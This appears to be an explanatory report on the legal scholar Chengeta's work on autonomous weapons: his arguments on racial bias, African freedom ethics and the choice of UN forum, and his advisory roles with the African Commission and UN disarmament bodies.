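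Chengeta proposes that states should be able to declare a weapon unlawful in itself if its development, its use and the prospects for accountability afterwards are incompatible with the right to non-discrimination. This would add to the existing tests of indiscriminate effect and unnecessary suffering. The new test would suit a weapon whose software mistakes dark-skinned people for attackers more often than it does other people, wherever anyone uses it. It would work less well for the decision to send machines only to Doomlee, because a racist police force could do the same with rifles, and the fault would lie with the police. Chengeta's test includes "use", so it blurs the difference between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful way of using a lawful one.

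### Can engineers remove the bias?

An obvious reply to Chengeta is that engineers can test for bias and reduce it. The best-known figures come from civilian software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In 2019 an American government study of face recognition found more false matches for people from East and West Africa and East Asia. Programs made in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that much of the problem comes from the training data and that developers can reduce it.

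These results are old, and current systems may have different error rates. They are also weak evidence about weapons, which may pick out people by their movements, phones or body heat. Outsiders can rarely run comparable tests on military software because armies keep it secret. A fair test would need to cover the places where the army will fight and the people there, because a system that passes in one country may fail in another.

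More recent work on autonomous weapons is mostly legal analysis. In *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic announced a 61-page report that found that the weapons threaten the rights to life, privacy, peaceful assembly and remedy. Human Rights Watch also predicts that the weapons will discriminate, but has not measured this. Diplomats returned to the subject in May 2023, when the Philippines and Canada asked the CCW's expert group for clearer wording on race and other kinds of bias, and Mexico wanted states to prevent bias rather than mitigate it. The group's final report mentioned measures to "reduce unintended bias" but not race. This was progress since 2019, but Chengeta had criticised this kind of wording in the American papers.

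Human soldiers and police officers are biased too, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges and Chengeta's own evidence about American police shows. If a machine shot fewer innocent people in Doomlee than the officers it replaced, and its errors fell more evenly, the residents would be safer. Chengeta mentions this possibility but, as in his thesis, does not say how he would weigh it. His best remaining argument is the woman's complaint that other districts get human officers, and that complaint doesn't depend on how many people the machines shoot.

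### The chair at Liverpool John Moores

The Centre for Human Rights at Pretoria describes Chengeta as a professor at Liverpool John Moores University, "appointed in 2024", in a biographical note that is the only source for the date. He probably became a professor that year, but he may well have joined the university earlier in a lower post. Chatham House's undated list of contributors to the 2022 book gives his title there as Reader in Law, the British rank just below professor. The university also added his chapter on racial oppression to its repository in May 2023, while DRONETHICS was still running.

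### African freedom ethics

The article he wrote with Gift Manyatera, a former dean of law at Midlands State, came out in the Midlands State University Law Review in May 2026. Its text and references date from about late 2021, and most of the web pages it cites were last checked that November. It therefore reflects Chengeta's views before he became a professor and doesn't cover later diplomacy or technology. The authors name South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council and Facebook as funders. Facebook's funding doesn't seem to have softened their criticism of technology companies, since they compare the extraction of Africans' data to colonial theft.

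In his earlier work on ubuntu, Chengeta made an African argument about dignity. Here he and Manyatera turn to political freedom. They coin the term "African freedom ethics" for the values of freedom from violence, discrimination and the domination of one people by another. They admit that Africa is diverse, but argue that the fight against slavery, colonialism and apartheid made these values common across the continent. Their evidence includes Thabo Mbeki's 1996 speech "I am an African", the African Union's aim of "silencing the guns", and the African Charter's rule that nothing justifies one people dominating another.

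Several powerful states want to judge autonomous weapons by humanitarian law alone. Chengeta and Manyatera object that this law regulates how the parties fight but does not cover whether one of them should have invaded the other. They also point to the law's origins, noting that twelve European states negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864, twenty years before colonial powers met in Berlin to divide up Africa.

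At a 2020 meeting in Bruges organised by the ICRC, one of the two authors said that humanitarian law might lack relevant African values, and another scholar asked which ones. The authors take this question as a common objection, that the law is already universal and complete. They accept that many of its rules also exist in African custom, as ICRC research has found, but reply that a universal law can still leave things out. They think humanitarian law is missing freedom from domination and discrimination, which *jus ad bellum* and human rights law protect better.

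This is a good answer to the question in Bruges, but the history behind it is selective. The authors write that all African countries were under colonial rule when states adopted the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but Ethiopia and Egypt were independent and signed them. More importantly, newly independent African states helped negotiate Additional Protocol I in the 1970s. Article 1(4) of the Protocol treats wars against colonial domination, foreign occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts. The authors cite this paragraph to explain which wars the CCW covers, but do not mention that it put part of what they call African freedom ethics into humanitarian law.

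There is also a good reason to keep the law on starting wars separate from the law on fighting them. The authors themselves explain that under the older doctrine of just war, a side without a just cause had no rights, so each side could claim that its enemies deserved no protection. Humanitarian law avoids this by applying the same rules to both sides.

Chengeta and Manyatera propose that a weapon should be unlawful in itself if it poses real risks to peace, for instance by making it easy for one state to attack another. They don't want to take away anyone's protection, and the ban would apply to both sides, so it would not bring back the old problem. But long-range missiles and bombers also make attacks easier, so they need to say how much easier is too much. Cheap autonomous weapons might also help a weak state defend itself against a strong one, which would serve the freedom from domination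 that they value.

### Is the CCW the wrong forum?

Because the CCW covers only armed conflict, Chengeta and Manyatera conclude that it may be the wrong place to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. They recommend negotiating under the General Assembly instead. Chengeta had reached much the same conclusion in the Chatham House chapter.

They use an example from December 2021 to show how much the choice of forum matters. Israel wanted to delete the words "international human rights law" from the expert group's draft report because the CCW deals with humanitarian law. India also refused to accept the words. Australia pointed out that human rights law applies in some circumstances. So a diplomat could exclude the main law on police killings without arguing that the police should be free to use autonomous weapons.

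A ban that applied only in war could leave Zura's police free to use the machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for domestic riot control. States could add a separate agreement on policing, but they would have to negotiate it outside the CCW.

Supporters of the CCW answer that the major military powers belong to it, which Canada gave as a reason for keeping the talks there. A General Assembly treaty might cover the police as well as armies, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia could stay out. Which forum is better therefore depends partly on whether armies that reject the treaty are a greater worry than police forces it doesn't cover.

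The General Assembly has since taken up the subject alongside the CCW talks. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which he published in 2024. *Because We Take Our Values to War*, a study of those submissions, records which forum each state prefers and whether the state mentions algorithmic, racial or gender bias.

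## What has he done as a campaigner and as an adviser to UN and African bodies?

By 2018 Chengeta was campaigning for a ban on AWS as well as writing about them, and he has since advised several bodies that discuss these weapons. His influence is clearest at the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union body that promotes and protects the rights in the African Charter, where a long draft study relies heavily on his work. At the UN he is one of many advisers, and it is hard to tell whose advice had any effect.

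### Campaigning for a ban

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations working in over 70 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots*. It wants a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control over the use of force. Chengeta's ICRAC profile, from about 2018, lists him as lead campaigner for Africa, and HCSS more recently called him the campaign's Africa lead and spokesperson.

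He is also a legal expert for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics and other specialists who press for limits on military robots. He sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, which brought together independent experts from several disciplines to inform the CCW talks. He was not a neutral member of that panel, since he was already campaigning openly for a ban.

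Chengeta argued for a ban on autonomous weapons in *South Africa should lead effort to ban killer robots*, a 2018 opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian timed for that April's CCW meeting in Geneva. Twenty-two states had called for a ban before the meeting, five of them African (Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe). On 9 April South Africa also called for one, on behalf of the African Group. Chengeta wanted South Africa to go further by banning the weapons in its own law and persuading other countries to join. He rejected the non-binding political declaration that some states preferred. He wrote that states could conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2019 if there was enough political pressure.

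That was very optimistic. In the same article he named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as heavy investors in these weapons, and any one of them could block a decision under the CCW's consensus rule. He also said that the question for governments was "really quite simple", namely whether machines should be allowed to make life-and-death decisions. He left out the dispute over what counts as human control, since a government can answer no and still believe that the officer who activates an AWS has made the decision.

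Chengeta complained in 2016 that few African states took part in the UN meetings, and he has since tried to change this. HCSS credits him with several high-level workshops for African diplomats in Geneva and South Africa, and with several presentations to the CCW's expert group. The University of Pretoria separately mentioned at least one of these events. When it publicised Chengeta's article in April 2018, it said he had recently organised an African Union high-level panel on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

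Chengeta may have influenced the African Group's 2018 statement to the expert group, either by helping with the wording or through his writing. The statement called dignity and humanity "the parents of all human rights". His thesis had called dignity the "mother right", and much of his ubuntu article was about humanity. But no document names him as a drafter, and human rights lawyers often describe dignity in this way.

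### The African Commission's study

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights first called for meaningful human control in 2015, when it said in a general comment on the right to life that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to such control. In February 2021 it extended the idea beyond weapons in its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), usually called Resolution 473. It asked states to keep all AI with far-reaching consequences for people under meaningful human control, and to codify this as a human rights principle.

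The resolution mentions uses of AI in criminal justice, elections and border control. It is not obvious what control would mean in these areas. If Chengeta's strict test for weapons were applied to them, a person would have to consider every decision in real time, which would defeat the purpose of much of this software.

In the same resolution, the Commission asked for more attention to ubuntu and to freedom from racial discrimination and from the domination of one people by another. Chengeta and Manyatera based their "African freedom ethics" on much the same values. The African Charter already contains the rules against discrimination and domination, so the overlap doesn't show that Chengeta wrote the resolution.

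The Commission also committed itself to a study of how AI, robotics and other new technologies affect human rights in Africa. Accounts of Chengeta's role differ. HCSS and the Centre for Human Rights at Pretoria both describe him as the study's principal investigator. But Solomon Ayele Dersso, the commissioner responsible for the study, thanks him in *Submission of the African Commission on Human and Peoples’ Rights’ Focal Point* (Dersso, 2025) as "the consultant providing technical assistance" through the Centre. When the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria (2025), invited comments on the draft, it said that Dersso and a fellow commissioner, Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, had led the work. The two descriptions of Chengeta are compatible if he did much of the research while the commissioners directed the study and took responsibility for it.

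In the months before May 2024, experts met to review an early draft. People from the technology industry joined human rights specialists at a larger meeting in Kigali on 30 September and 1 October (Dersso, 2024, *Inter-Session Activity Report*). The Commission released the revised draft for public comment on 8 April 2025.

The African Commission's draft *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) deals with autonomous weapons systems mainly under the right to life and the right of peoples to peace. In its strictest passage, on policing, the drafters argue that applying the rule that killing must be a last resort takes human judgement, awareness of the situation and intuition. They conclude that the rule "excludes without exception" any reliance on autonomy or algorithmic decisions in matters of lethal force.

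This goes further than the 2015 general comment, which accepted machine autonomy as long as people kept meaningful control over it. Read literally, it might even stop an officer from relying on software that only identifies a suspect as armed. The drafters make more cautious claims about war, writing that AWS "may be incapable" of distinction and proportionality and could create an accountability gap. They also warn that terrorists could acquire the weapons, that facial recognition may misidentify people of colour, and that AWS could make it easier to resort to violence.

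The drafters acknowledge that AI can save lives, for example in bomb disposal and hostage rescue. But their discussion of the right to life doesn't address whether AWS might save civilians too, a possibility Chengeta had conceded in his thesis.

That discussion cites five of Chengeta's own works and in places presents his views as those of "stakeholders". For instance, the drafters write that several stakeholders have stressed meaningful human control, and the footnote lists Chengeta's article on the subject, the 2013 UN report he had assisted with, and articles by other scholars. Other footnotes do cite the Kigali meeting. A specialist may reasonably cite himself, but readers who take "stakeholders" to mean the people consulted in Kigali will think the draft has more independent support than it does.

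The drafters recommend that the Commission begin with two declarations, one on civilian AI and one on military AI, including AWS. A model law for states to adapt would follow, and eventually a binding African framework convention, a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves the details to later agreements. Chengeta wrote in 2018 that non-binding measures would not be enough. The plan is consistent with that view because the declarations are only a first step, though the convention could take many years to reach.

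Chengeta considers the CCW the wrong forum for AWS, but the drafters also praise it as an "excellent example" of an adaptable treaty because its structure let states add a protocol on blinding laser weapons. They don't mention the consensus rule that has held up the talks on AWS.

The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL, 2025) and four African organisations sent joint comments on the draft study. They wanted it to deal directly with privacy, including surveillance, and to say more about freedom of association and civil society's role in making AI policy. The draft has no separate section on privacy, probably because it goes through the rights in the African Charter, which has no article on privacy. This is still a strange gap, since Resolution 473 named privacy among the rights at risk. MISA, a southern African media freedom organisation, also mentions privacy in *African Commission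 study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025). None of the main recommendations ICNL lists is about weapons.

The Commission had still not adopted the AI study in May 2026, more than five years after ordering it. The Alkamba Times' *African Commission Ends 87th Session in Banjul with Key Rights Resolution* (2026) lists a study on climate change among the documents adopted at that month's session, but not the AI study. Dersso (2026), in *Working Group on Extractive Industries, Environment and Human Rights Violations*, wrote that he was finishing the last revision and would present the study at a private session in July. Whether the Commission adopted it there is unconfirmed.

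### The Commission's advice to the UN

The Commission has sent its views to the UN twice. In 2024 it answered the Secretary-General's request for views on AWS. Dersso reports that he stressed meaningful human control, accountability and remedies for victims, but he doesn't mention Chengeta in connection with that submission. He does thank Chengeta in the 2025 submission, which is about military AI in general.

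Dersso bases his argument on Article 23 of the African Charter, which gives all peoples a right to national and international peace and security. He argues that a government that treats peace as a right must not only refrain from aggression but also ask whether its military AI makes conflict more likely or harms particular groups. Chengeta and Manyatera similarly argue that humanitarian law alone is too narrow a standard for autonomous weapons.

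Dersso also insists that human rights law governs the use of AI in violence short of armed conflict, which the CCW leaves out. He asks for openness about how states develop and transfer military AI, and for both institutions and individuals to answer for violations. He also wants countries to share technical knowledge, because states cannot regulate what they don't understand. His examples are GPS jamming that affected flights in eastern Congo and the use of armed drones by Islamic State's West African branch.

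The submission also discusses mining. Military AI depends on minerals such as cobalt and lithium, which are abundant in Africa, and armed groups fight over mines and use what they extract to fund wars. Dersso therefore wants the rules on military AI to cover its supply chain. Phones and electric cars need the same minerals, though, so rules for armies alone would do little to reduce this harm. Dersso, who chairs the Commission's working group on extractive industries, probably contributed more to this part than Chengeta did.

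Dersso does not ask for a ban on AWS in the submission and mentions human control only briefly, so Chengeta's contribution to it was evidently not a restatement of his campaign arguments.

### The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Chengeta to his Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, apparently for a term beginning in January 2024. Dauramanzi gives no starting date, but quotes Chengeta welcoming a UN resolution on autonomous weapons from "last October", which must mean 2023. That resolution led to the African Commission's 2024 paper. Chengeta was still on the Board in June 2026, when *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), a membership list from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), named him as one of the Board's 15 members.

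The Board advises the Secretary-General on arms limitation and disarmament, and serves as UNIDIR's board of trustees. It is not a human rights body, and it doesn't hear complaints from victims or rule on whether a state has broken the law. Governments are free to ignore its advice. Many of its members come from diplomacy and security policy, including Federica Mogherini, the European Union's former foreign policy chief, and the chair, D. B. Venkatesh Varma, a retired Indian ambassador. Chengeta is a somewhat unusual member because, as he told the newspaper, he examines disarmament from the perspective of human rights law.

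Guterres, however, did not need persuading on autonomous weapons, because he had called for a ban well before Chengeta joined the Board. The clearest link between the Board and Chengeta's other work is in the African Commission's draft. It cites a 2024 UN report on the Board's work when it discusses the part AI may play in making and using small arms, which kill far more Africans than autonomous weapons do.

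### Other advisory work

Chengeta is also a member of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international group of experts that the Dutch government set up in 2023 and that published its main report in 2025. He can accept that armies will use AI, as the group's name implies, and still want to ban weapons that nobody meaningfully controls, because most military software doesn't fire weapons.

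According to HCSS, the UN Human Rights Council consulted Chengeta for its study of new military technologies and human rights. The Council probably suited him better than the disarmament bodies, since it can consider policing as well as war.

HCSS also writes that he has given evidence to parliamentary committees in several countries, including the United Kingdom, and that a House of Lords report on AWS cites his contributions. The report must be *Proceed with Caution*, which UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023) dates to 1 December 2023. But the claim about Chengeta comes from his biography. UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a hearing on 29 June, lists Christian Enemark, who led the drone project at Southampton, as a witness, but not Chengeta. The Lords could still have cited Chengeta's published work.

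### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The treaty that Chengeta hoped to see by the end of 2019 still did not exist at the end of 2026. In 2023, Guterres asked states to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on weapons that work without human control or oversight. The CCW's expert group had the more modest task of drafting elements of a possible instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding, and reporting to a review conference in November 2026. Even if the conference accepted the group's whole report, states would still have to negotiate the treaty.

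The General Assembly, Chengeta's preferred forum, held consultations on AWS in New York in May 2025, but these were not treaty negotiations. He has had more success with the idea of human control, which most states now accept in some form, though they still disagree about how much control a person must have. A CCW agreement would not cover police use of the weapons, which would be left to another treaty.
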